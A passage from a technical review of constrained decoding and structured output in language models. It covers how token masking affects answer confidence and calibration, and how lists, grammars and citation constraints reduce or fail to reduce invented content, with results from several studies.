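Google Cloud's *Structured output* gives the most direct warning about required fields. Fields are optional by default, and marking one as required forces the model to provide a value. If the prompt doesn't contain enough context, the model relies mainly on its training data. The guide recommends allowing `null` to reduce hallucinations. In its example, a weather report gives no wind speed for Tuesday or Wednesday, so the sample output has `null` for both days.

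A schema can also let the model leave a field out. An example recipe schema in Google's Gemini guide has an optional field for preparation time. The source text never mentions preparation time, and the sample output omits the field. OpenAI does not allow omitted fields, so its customers must use `null` instead.

OpenAI also suggests telling the model in the prompt to return empty values or a particular sentence when the input doesn't fit the task. This can work for a text field, but in a closed list the mask blocks both unless the developer has added them to the permitted values.

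Advice on keeping schemas simple can work against these remedies. Google Cloud recommends fewer optional fields when a schema is too complex for its system to accept. Anthropic limits each request to 24 optional fields, because each one roughly doubles part of the grammar. Anthropic also advises developers to make fields required where possible and to have Claude fill in a default value where a reasonable one always exists. A default is harmless for a preference such as Celsius or Fahrenheit, but a default for a customer's age or the date of a contract would be a fabrication.

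Some software also requires fields that the developer didn't intend to require. When a developer defines a schema as a Java class, Anthropic's library marks every field as required, even fields the developer has explicitly labelled as not required.

One reply in the OpenAI forum thread suggests reducing the number of escape values by letting the model return either the complete record or a short object with a label such as "insufficient_info". OpenAI doesn't permit such a choice at the top level of a schema, so the developer has to place it inside a field. This single choice covers the whole record and should use only one of the 16 multi-type fields that Anthropic allows per request. But if a document contains only nine of ten required facts, the model must either omit all nine or invent the tenth, unless the individual fields also allow `null`.

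## Confidence and calibration under constraints

Programs that use language models often act on an answer only if the model's confidence in it is above a threshold, and send the rest to a person. A constraint can undermine this filter, because rescaling the probabilities after the mask makes each permitted answer look more certain.

### What a probability means after masking

Suppose a schema has a field for whether an insurance policy covers a claim, and the field allows only "covered" and "excluded". Without a mask, the model gives `covered` a probability of 0.03 and `excluded` 0.0016. Nearly all the remaining probability is on the start of a sentence explaining that the policy doesn't mention such claims. The mask blocks that sentence, so the probability of `covered` rises to 0.03 ÷ 0.0316, or 0.95, although the evidence has not changed.

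The 0.03 is the probability that the model would write `covered` at that point without constraints. The 0.95 is the probability that it would write `covered` given that it wrote one of the two permitted values. *JevBench* (2026), a test suite for models that return probabilities over a list of choices, expresses the second quantity as the option's probability divided by the total probability of all options on the list. *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026) warns that a similar figure, calculated over two fixed candidates, shows only which of the two the model prefers.

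Token masking and exact conditioning can also give different probabilities for answers of several tokens, as they did for "John Small" in the two-name example. Nie and colleagues warn that this difference affects anyone who needs calibrated uncertainty over structured outputs, but they did not measure calibration.

### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures how far confidence is from accuracy. The software sorts answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right:

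ECE = sum over bins of (answers in the bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

A perfectly calibrated set scores 0. The invented example below has ten answers, and the software returns the same ones whichever probability it reports.

| Number of answers | Probability without the mask | Valid mass | Probability after masking | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 4 |
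| 5 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 2 |

Without the mask, the two groups fall into different bins, and the ECE is ½ × |0.80 − 0.76| + ½ × |0.40 − 0.38| = 0.03. After masking, all ten answers share a bin with 60% accuracy and 95% confidence, so the ECE is 0.35.

The mask also hides which group is more reliable. A common measure of this is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It falls from 0.71 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing.

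Masking can also improve calibration. Suppose all ten answers were right and the model had put the missing probability on other wordings of the same answers. The ECE would then be 0.43 without the mask and 0.05 with it. The effect of rescaling on calibration therefore depends on whether the removed tokens expressed doubt or the same answer in another form.

### Forced choices and free-text answers

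*LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) measured confidence in several ways on five classification tasks with 3 to 151 labels. The table gives averages over nine open models.

| Source of the confidence score | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten free-text answers | 0.724 | 0.254 | 0.569 |
| Model's own true/false check of its free-text answer | 0.724 | 0.227 | 0.741 |
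| Plain label, exact conditioning | 0.723 | 0.223 | 0.764 |
| Plain label, token masking | 0.723 | 0.223 | 0.763 |
| JSON label, exact conditioning | 0.713 | 0.222 | 0.760 |
| JSON label, token masking | 0.715 | 0.222 | 0.762 |

Exact conditioning and token masking gave the same expected calibration error (ECE), so masking's step-by-step distortion had no measurable effect on average calibration on these tasks, probably because the models seldom gave answers outside the list of labels. Asking for JSON also made little difference.

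These results don't show what the mask itself does to calibration. The free-text rows use a different kind of confidence score, and the researchers drew the ten answers at a low sampling temperature, which makes a model repeat its most likely answer more often. They also tested free-text answers with no confidence score, but counted the model as 100% sure of each one, so the ECE of 0.276 is the error rate.

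Cook and Song also measured how often forcing an answer changed it from wrong to right or from right to wrong. With plain labels, this happened on at most 0.05% of examples in any dataset for Gemma 4 31B. Llama 3.2 1B was much less stable. On a set of banking requests, forcing a label corrected 1.7% of its answers and changed 11.6% from right to wrong.

Even a larger model's answers could change when it had to write JSON. On a sentiment task, the constrained run of Qwen3 14B changed 7.5% of the answers from wrong to right and 8.9% from right to wrong. Accuracy fell by only 1.4 points, although about one answer in six had changed. The constrained run also supplied the opening characters of the JSON. Those characters probably caused most of the changes, because masking under greedy decoding doesn't alter an output that is already valid.

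Older chat models often wrote a different answer from the one with the highest first-token probability. *My Answer is C* (2024) concluded that first-token probabilities are a poor guide to what models write, especially on sensitive topics where a model may refuse. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers were generally more accurate than first-token answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

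A forced choice can also differ from the written answer because of tokenization. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) gives an example in which one answer has two token forms, with and without a leading space, each with probability 0.25, and another answer has a single form with probability 0.40. The first answer has the higher total probability, 0.50, but a greedy decoder writes the second.

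### Discarded probability as a warning

Software can record the valid mass at the step where it fills in a value and treat a low valid mass as a warning. In the insurance example, the valid mass is 0.0316, so the mask has discarded about 97% of the probability. A program could send an answer like this to a person for review, even though its masked confidence is 95%.

The unmasked probability is the masked probability times the valid mass, but it is useful to keep both factors. An unmasked probability of 0.45 could come from a valid mass of 1 and a masked probability of 0.45, which means the model divides its probability among permitted answers. It could also come from a valid mass of 0.50 and a masked probability of 0.90, which means the model strongly favors one permitted answer over the others but puts half its probability on outputs that aren't permitted. The list of permitted answers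 might lack the right one only in the second case.

*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea most closely. The prompt quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and then asked how many of 100 readers would answer correctly. The software read only the probabilities that the model assigned to five permitted answers: 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The models usually began by answering the quoted question instead. In one case, Qwen3-4B assigned `A` a probability of almost 1 and the five permitted numbers a combined probability of about five in a trillion. The software still produced a forecast by rescaling those tiny probabilities.

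The researchers suggest treating a prompt as suspect if the permitted options get less than half the probability on most questions. They started the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", which moved most of the probability onto the numbers. They ran a similar test on a method called P(True), in which a model judges whether its own answer is true or false. The table gives the AUROC of the rescaled scores, averaged over three Qwen3 models.

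| What the model judged | Options had almost no probability | Options had most of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a reader would answer correctly | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Its own answers on MMLU | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Its own answers on TriviaQA, a trivia test | 0.86 | 0.87 |

The warning was justified for the forecast, since the score was no better than chance until the model reached the point of giving a number. It was not justified for the model's judgements of its own answers, because the probabilities of "True" and "False" still reflected whether the answer was right, even though they were tiny and the model was about to write a letter label instead.

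In that test, the unmasked probability of "True" had an AUROC of 0.47 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.86 after rescaling against "False". Discarding the other tokens helped because their probabilities mostly reflected how the model would phrase its verdict.

A high valid mass doesn't guarantee good calibration either. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so lower is better. Even after the added opening, the forecasts scored 0.254, slightly worse than the 0.250 from always forecasting 50%.

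These tests show when a prompt is suspect, but a developer also needs to know whether answers to the same prompt are wrong more often when their valid mass is lower. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* reports a correlation between valid mass and correctness that suggests they are, but averaging valid mass over a whole output mixes the values with brackets and field names.

When the warning appears, Guo and colleagues recommend looking at the most probable token overall and letting the model continue without a constraint. The continuation may be a harmless introduction, another wording of a permitted answer, or a statement that none of the options fits. This requires access to token probabilities, which many commercial interfaces don't provide.

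The outputs of some specialized models may hide or reveal this kind of doubt. Jev is a commercial model that returns probabilities over a list of choices. *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (2026) fits Jev's true/false probabilities with a formula that includes a third, unresolved share. Working backwards from that formula gave better probability estimates than Jev's raw output.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions sometimes refuses to choose. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) reports that it refused 46% of lists made up of random choices, but fewer than 1% of yes/no questions. Adding "none of the above" to one refused request got the model to answer. A refusal comes with no probabilities or explanation, so a program can't tell how poorly the choices fit.

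### Sample weights and correctness

Methods that correct masking by weighting several samples also produce a confidence score. Loula and colleagues grouped samples that gave equivalent results and divided each group's summed weight by the total weight. They then measured the correlation between each result's share of the weight and its score on the task.

| Task | Correction for masking | Correction and task-specific check | Correction, check and resampling |
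|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-SQL | 0.810 | 0.796 | 0.810 |
| Goal inference | 0.138 | 0.677 | 0.793 |
| Molecules | 0.218 | 0.570 | 0.826 |
| Data-science code | 0.217 | 0.289 | 0.370 |

On text-to-SQL, the correlation was already 0.81 with the grammar correction alone. In goal inference, it rose from 0.138 to 0.793, but the grammar correction cannot explain the rise because every version compared included it. Most of the rise came with the task-specific check, which simulates the plan, and the rest came with resampling.

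Even the 0.81 may come mainly from agreement among the samples rather than from the correction. If eight of ten samples give the same result, that result gets a large share of the total weight even when all the weights are equal. The data-science task used no grammar, so there was no masking to correct and the weights in the first column were all equal. Its correlation of 0.217 must therefore come from agreement among the samples. The study has no comparable figure for uncorrected text-to-SQL samples.

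Confidence scores can correlate strongly with accuracy and still be poorly calibrated. For example, halving every score would leave the correlation unchanged, but the scores would no longer match the accuracy.

The average weight of masked samples estimates Z_C, the total probability of all valid outputs. Dividing by the total weight also discards this estimate. If every weight were a thousand times smaller, the normalized confidence scores would be the same, but the average would show that the model hardly ever produces a valid output without the mask.

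### Confidence fields in JSON

A developer can also add a confidence field to the schema for the model to fill in. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) compared such a field with other scores for a small model, Gemma 2 2B, that always wrote under an enforced schema. Nearly all the questions asked for information from a supplied passage, and about 81% of the answers were right. The last column shows how many answers a program could accept if at least 90% of the accepted answers had to be right.

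| Confidence score | ECE | AUROC | Answers accepted at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field in the same JSON object | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0% |
| Separate call, with a reason before the score | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.5% |
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.11 | 0.80 | 71.8% |

The confidence field had a low ECE but was almost useless for separating right answers from wrong ones. It took only eight different values over more than 10,000 answers, mostly close to the overall accuracy of 81%. If the field had always been 81%, its ECE would have been zero, but a program couldn't have used it to choose which answers to check. Rescaling the scores afterwards can correct poor calibration, but it doesn't change their order.

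The researchers calculated the token probabilities without the mask and used only the tokens in the answer field. Averaging over the whole output, including brackets and field names, lowered the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.64.

Adding the confidence field may also make the answers less accurate. On six other sets of questions, the model got 60.4% right with the field and 65.4% without it. On the original questions, accuracy fell by only about one point.

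Cook and Song also asked for confidence in JSON but did not enforce the format. Percentages were slightly more informative when given after the label (AUROC 0.658) than before it (0.618). A five-step scale from "not at all confident" to "completely confident" was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.150 after the label compared with 0.212 for percentages. Both kinds of stated confidence separated right from wrong answers less well than token probabilities did.

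Letting the model reason first can make the answer's token probability less useful, because a model that has written faulty reasoning may be almost certain of the wrong number that follows. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) tested five models on maths problems without constraining their output. For every model and dataset, scores that included the reasoning tokens had a lower ECE than scores based only on the final answer. A developer should therefore include the reasoning in such a score but leave out the JSON syntax.

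A rigid format can also leave stated confidence high when accuracy is low. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026), fine-tuned models stopped writing out their reasoning when the prompt asked for an answer inside tags. Their stated confidence averaged 84.0%, but only 57.2% of their answers were right. The prompt requested the format, but nothing enforced it. The training examples also contained just two confidence values, 90 and 10, which may explain much of the overconfidence.

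Some models use the confidence field to indicate that they are guessing. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asks questions with four options, so 25% confidence is equivalent to a random guess. Anthropic's models and Google's Gemini 3 models almost never refused to answer and gave lower confidence when unsure. A confidence field could therefore partly replace an escape value, but only if the program checks the confidence before using the answer.

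### The comparison that is missing

None of these studies compares one model's calibration on the same prompt with and without enforcement, and no other study that does so has come to light. Such an experiment would use a fixed set of questions, including some that cannot be answered from the supplied text. The researchers would calculate the probability of each permitted answer without a mask, under exact conditioning, and with token masking. They would then pick one answer per question and use each of the three probabilities in turn as its confidence score, so that any difference in ECE or AUROC came only from how the probability was calculated.

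The researchers would also collect many free-text answers to each question and sort them by meaning, with a category for "cannot tell". If the discarded probability mostly represents other wordings, the masked probabilities should match how often each answer appears in free text. If it mostly represents doubt, masked confidence should be most inflated where the valid answers had little probability before masking, and adding an escape value should reduce the error.

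Stated confidence would need a separate test, using the same JSON request with and without the constraint. Under greedy decoding, the mask cannot change a number in an output that was already valid, so the researchers would need a model that often breaks the format, and should report the cases where it does separately.

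## Constraints that exclude false or invented content

A constraint can encode facts about the world as well as a format. If a developer limits a field to the functions in a programming library, or a query to the columns in a database, the model cannot invent a function or column name. It can still choose the wrong name from the allowed list, and it cannot choose the right one if the list omits it.

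Suppose a model has to name the library function that sorts a table. Over many attempts, it names the right function 30% of the time, a different real function 20%, and a nonexistent function 50%. Exact conditioning on a list of functions would change these shares as follows.

| Answer | No list | Complete list of real functions | Same list without the right function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right function | 30% | 60% | 0% |
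| Real but wrong function | 20% | 40% | 100% |
| Nonexistent function | 50% | 0% | 0% |

With the complete list, false answers fall from 70% to 40%. But answers with a real function that does the wrong thing become twice as common. These errors are harder to notice because the program may run and return a wrong result, instead of stopping with an error as it would if the function didn't exist.

### Turning a list into a mask

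To enforce a list, software can store it as a trie, the same kind of tree that CARS uses for forbidden beginnings. Xu and Bouyarmane give an example with three permitted values: `medical_billing`, `medical_coding` and `medical_records`. They share a branch for `medical_`, which then splits into three. Before generation starts, the software records which tokens can come next at each point in the tree. With a tiny vocabulary, the result looks like this.

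| Text so far | Tokens the mask allows |
|---|---|
| (nothing) | `medical` |
| `medical` | `_bill`, `_cod`, `_rec` |
| `medical_bill` or `medical_cod` | `ing` |
| `medical_rec` | `ords` |
| Any complete value | the end marker |

During generation, the software only has to look up the current row.

Long lists can exceed what commercial interfaces accept. Xu and Bouyarmane cite limits of 1,000 values for OpenAI and about 120 for Google's Gemini. Their own software prepared a list of 10,000 values in about 40 milliseconds, fast enough to build a new list for each question, for example from documents just returned by a search.

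The same method works for a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between named things, such as a "capital of" link from Canberra to Australia. *NaviGATE* (2026) puts the name of every entity in the graph into a trie, so each completed answer names something the graph contains. Other systems constrain whole chains of links. According to *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026), GCR builds its trie from chains up to a fixed length, while Decoding on Graph updates its trie during generation.

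Constraints can limit quotations to text from the source document. FullCite, a system described in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026), requires a document identifier and a word-for-word quotation after every claim. Its software tracks whether the model is writing a claim, an identifier or a quotation, so that it can apply this limit to the quotations. *When Copying Is Hard* (2026) points out that a decoder restricted in this way must also determine when to start copying and where to stop.

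### Rules that every right answer satisfies

A constraint can exclude false answers without listing any facts. Nguyen and colleagues tested such validity constraints on the Last Letter task, where every right answer has exactly four letters. When ten models reasoned freely before answering, requiring a four-letter answer raised their average score by 8.3 points over a format-only constraint. Llama 3 8B gained the most, rising 17.4 points from 53.6% to 71.0%.

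Much of this gain came from correcting slips in the final step. The mask restored the missing letter in the "oya" example, removed an extra letter from "aaday", and removed the spaces from "h e n e". The rule doesn't identify the right letters, so it helps only when a model's errors often break the rule. SmolLM3-3B scored 0.2% with reasoning inside JSON, and adding the rule didn't change that score.

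Restricting answers to a list of labels also helps weaker models most. Xu and Bouyarmane compared six models on four classification tasks, and a masked method had the best score in 21 of the 24 combinations. On CLINC150, a set of requests with 150 possible labels, the mask raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 8.8% to 32.8%. Without the mask, only 10.4% of that model's answers matched a label.

For stronger models, the same list sometimes lowered accuracy. On CLINC150, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 72.4% to 63.0% and Gemma 3 12B's fell from 87.6% to 83.0%, although 99.6% of Gemma's unmasked answers counted as valid. Since greedy masking leaves valid answers unchanged, the scoring probably explains much of this loss. The researchers matched unmasked answers to the nearest label, so a slightly misspelled answer could still be scored as correct, while the mask would have blocked it partway through.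 Qwen3-8B reached 73.8% when it reasoned before choosing a label under the mask.

### Real functions in program code

Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, tested whether a grammar could stop models from inventing library features. They built the grammar automatically from the documentation inside each Python library. The model writes freely until it reaches a library name, such as `np.` for the numerical library NumPy. The next characters must spell a documented function or constant, and any arguments must fit the function's description.

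The study tested three small open models on three benchmarks that require libraries. The table shows the percentage of programs that failed because of an invented feature and the percentage that passed all their tests.

| Benchmark | Model | Invented features, no mask | Invented features, mask | Passed, no mask | Passed, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | Gemma 2 2B | 10.4 | 12.6 | 5.9 | 6.3 |
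| DS-1000 | Granite 3B | 10.4 | 6.7 | 8.9 | 6.5 |
| DS-1000 | Qwen3 8B | 6.7 | 6.6 | 34.2 | 29.9 |
| Odex | Gemma 2 2B | 5.4 | 4.8 | 23.5 | 20.8 |
| Odex | Granite 3B | 8.9 | 8.2 | 18.0 | 18.6 |
| Odex | Qwen3 8B | 6.0 | 4.4 | 33.2 | 28.3 |
| BigCodeBench | Gemma 2 2B | 22.2 | 18.1 | 10.0 | 11.5 |
| BigCodeBench | Granite 3B | 18.4 | 21.2 | 16.0 | 12.7 |
| BigCodeBench | Qwen3 8B | 7.6 | 8.2 | 40.9 | 38.5 |

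The paper highlights reductions in invented features of 0.7 points on Odex and 3.7 on DS-1000, but both figures come from Granite 3B. Across all nine comparisons, the rate of invented features fell in six and rose in three, with an average reduction of 0.6 points. The share of programs that passed fell by an average of 1.9 points. Each program came from a single run with random sampling, so chance may explain some smaller differences.

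The grammar missed most invented features because it could check only calls that included the library's name. If a program imports `CountVectorizer` and then calls it directly with an invented argument, the grammar does not connect the call to its library. The measure also counted errors such as passing the wrong type of data to a real function. The researchers examined 200 failures from each benchmark and judged that a grammar could plausibly catch 18% of them on DS-1000, 10.5% on Odex and 7% on BigCodeBench.

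### Facts, quotations and references

Constraints based on knowledge graphs and quotations are better at making an output faithful to its source than at making its conclusion true. GCR's mask guarantees that the chain of facts GCR shows exists in the graph, but it does not cover the steps in which GCR proposes and combines answers. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* reports that removing the mask hardly changed accuracy on CWQ, a set of complex questions, but made correct answers much less likely to come with a chain that exists in the graph. The constraint therefore mainly reduced the number of correct answers with invented support. A chain that exists in the graph may also fail to address the question, and if the graph contains an error, a model that follows it faithfully can reach a false answer.

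Models often change a few words when they quote, and quotation constraints solve this problem. *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) has the model mark relevant passages by adding tags to the source text, while a mask prevents it from changing the wording. This guarantee failed in about 56 of 255,312 outputs (0.022%). With the same prompts, adding the mask improved F1 by up to 45 points. Most of the remaining errors came from marking the wrong passages.

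FullCite has a similar limit. Its mask guarantees that a quotation occurs in the document, but it doesn't constrain the claim before the quotation. A model could write a false claim and follow it with a genuine quotation about something else. Checking whether the quotation supports the claim requires another method.

The best-known comparison of software tools for constraining references to documents has no unconstrained baseline. *Guided Decoding and Its Critical Role in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Uğur, Yılmaz and colleagues, 2025) compares Outlines, XGrammar and LM Format Enforcer, three programs used to enforce a citation format. Two models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, received questions about Turkish legal documents along with passages from a search, and had to cite the documents they used.

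| Model | Worked examples in the prompt | Range of wrong-reference rates across the three tools |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0 | 0.49–0.65% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1 | 0.32–0.73% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2 | 0.12–0.30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 3.06–3.20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 0.24–0.53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2 | 0.06–0.48% |

For Llama, one example in the prompt reduced wrong references far more than any change of tool. The paper's text says LM Format Enforcer had the lowest rate in every setting, but its table shows this in only three of the six. Some differences also come from very few errors. If the rates are shares of the 1,622 references in the two-example data, 0.06% is about one error and 0.48% is about eight.

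Because every condition used enforcement, the experiment cannot show whether it reduced wrong references. The paper also describes a rule for the form of an identifier, not a list of the documents that the search returned, so an invented identifier in the right form would pass. A developer could prevent this by allowing only the identifiers of documents returned for each question, though the model could still cite the wrong one.

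### A real item in place of the right one

Xu and Bouyarmane give an extreme example of valid but false output. They used a mask to restrict answers to the 74,719 codes in the 2026 edition of ICD-10-CM, the American list of diagnosis codes. Every answer was therefore a real code, but none was the right one. Software that only checked whether each code existed would have found no errors. The mask didn't lower accuracy, though, because answers produced without it and then matched to the nearest code were also never right.

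A mask can also create a substitution directly. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in the programming language TypeScript, where the task was to count even and odd palindromes, numbers that read the same in both directions. Without a mask, the model called a function named `isPalindrome` and defined it further down, which TypeScript allows. The constraint software accepted only functions that already existed, but it blocked the name after the model had written `is`. The model then finished with `isNaN`, a built-in function that checks whether a value is not a number.

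The resulting program was valid TypeScript but counted the wrong thing. The model then wrote a helper function, `isN`, and never used it. In other runs, the same substitution led the model to repeat itself until it reached a limit. The same problem occurred in the "John Small" example, where a likely beginning forced the decoder into an unlikely ending.

A valid substitute can also omit what the user asked for. In an example from Miranda-Pena and colleagues, the user wanted a horizontal stem plot, a chart that draws a line to each data point. The unmasked model used an argument that did not exist in the library. With the mask, it used three real arguments that set the style of the lines and markers, but none that made the plot horizontal.

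*Generative Compilation* (2026) identifies one reason for such errors. The mask removes a token without giving the model an explanation, and the model cannot revise what it has already written. The paper proposes checking unfinished programs with an ordinary compiler and giving the model the error messages.

Repairing finished programs also worked better than masking in the experiment by Miranda-Pena and colleagues. On Odex, the mask lowered the share of Qwen3 8B's programs that passed from 33.2% to 28.3%. Having OpenAI's o3-mini repair the failed programs raised it to 39.5%. The comparison gives repair an advantage, because the repair used a second model and was applied only to programs known to have failed.

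### When the constraint excludes the truth

An overly strict rule can do more harm than the errors it prevents. The TypeScript software did not support importing code, defining new types, or calling a function before defining it. It would have rejected 982 (23%) of the 4,231 valid programs that Gemma 2 2B wrote without a mask.

Biagiola and colleagues tested the mask with six models and three sampling temperatures on one or two benchmarks. More programs passed their tests without the mask in all 24 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 22. At the lowest temperature, Qwen2.5 32B passed 82.3% of HumanEval problems without the mask and 72.3% with it.

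They then tested how much the strictness of the rule mattered by having the models write files from descriptions in TOML, a simple format for configuration files. The researchers first enforced TOML's full grammar, then removed optional features one at a time. The table shows the percentage of files that exactly matched the reference.

| Rule | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B |
|---|---|---|---|
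| No mask | 31.3 | 40.3 | 62.5 |
| Full grammar | 48.1 | 41.3 | 62.5 |
| No comments | 48.1 | 41.3 | 62.5 |
| No space before an equals sign | 28.6 | 39.7 | 1.9 |
| No optional spaces | 33.9 | 29.2 | 15.7 |

The full grammar helped the smallest model most and harmed none of the models. But forbidding a single optional space reduced the largest model's score by 97%, mainly because about 97% of its outputs hit the time or token limit. Banning comments had no effect on exact matches.

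The banned space carried no information, so the model could still write every correct file in a slightly different form. Training or better sampling might therefore recover the lost accuracy. Biagiola and colleagues trained models to write TypeScript that the rule accepted, which raised Qwen2.5 32B's masked score on HumanEval from 72.3% to 77.6%. The same model still scored 82.0% without the mask. They did not test exact conditioning. *Language Models Need Some Space* suggests designing programming languages with fewer ways to write the same thing.

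If a list of allowed answers lacks the true one, neither training nor sampling can make the model give it. For example, if a company appointed a new director last week and the list dates from last month, the model cannot name that director.

Up-to-date documentation can still leave out real items. Miranda-Pena and colleagues' grammar rejected `tf.int32`, a real TensorFlow data type, because the descriptions it used did not define the name. They cite incomplete documentation as one reason fewer programs passed their tests under the mask.

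One remedy is to let the list grow, as in the memory system for AI agents described in *To Know is to Construct* (2026). The system normally restricts the model to concepts already in its trie, but when something new appears, the model can write a name freely and the software adds it to the trie. This keeps the list current, but if the model invents a name, the mask will allow it from then on as if it were real. If the list must stay fixed, a developer can add a "not on the list" option and check answers where the mask removed most of the model's probability.
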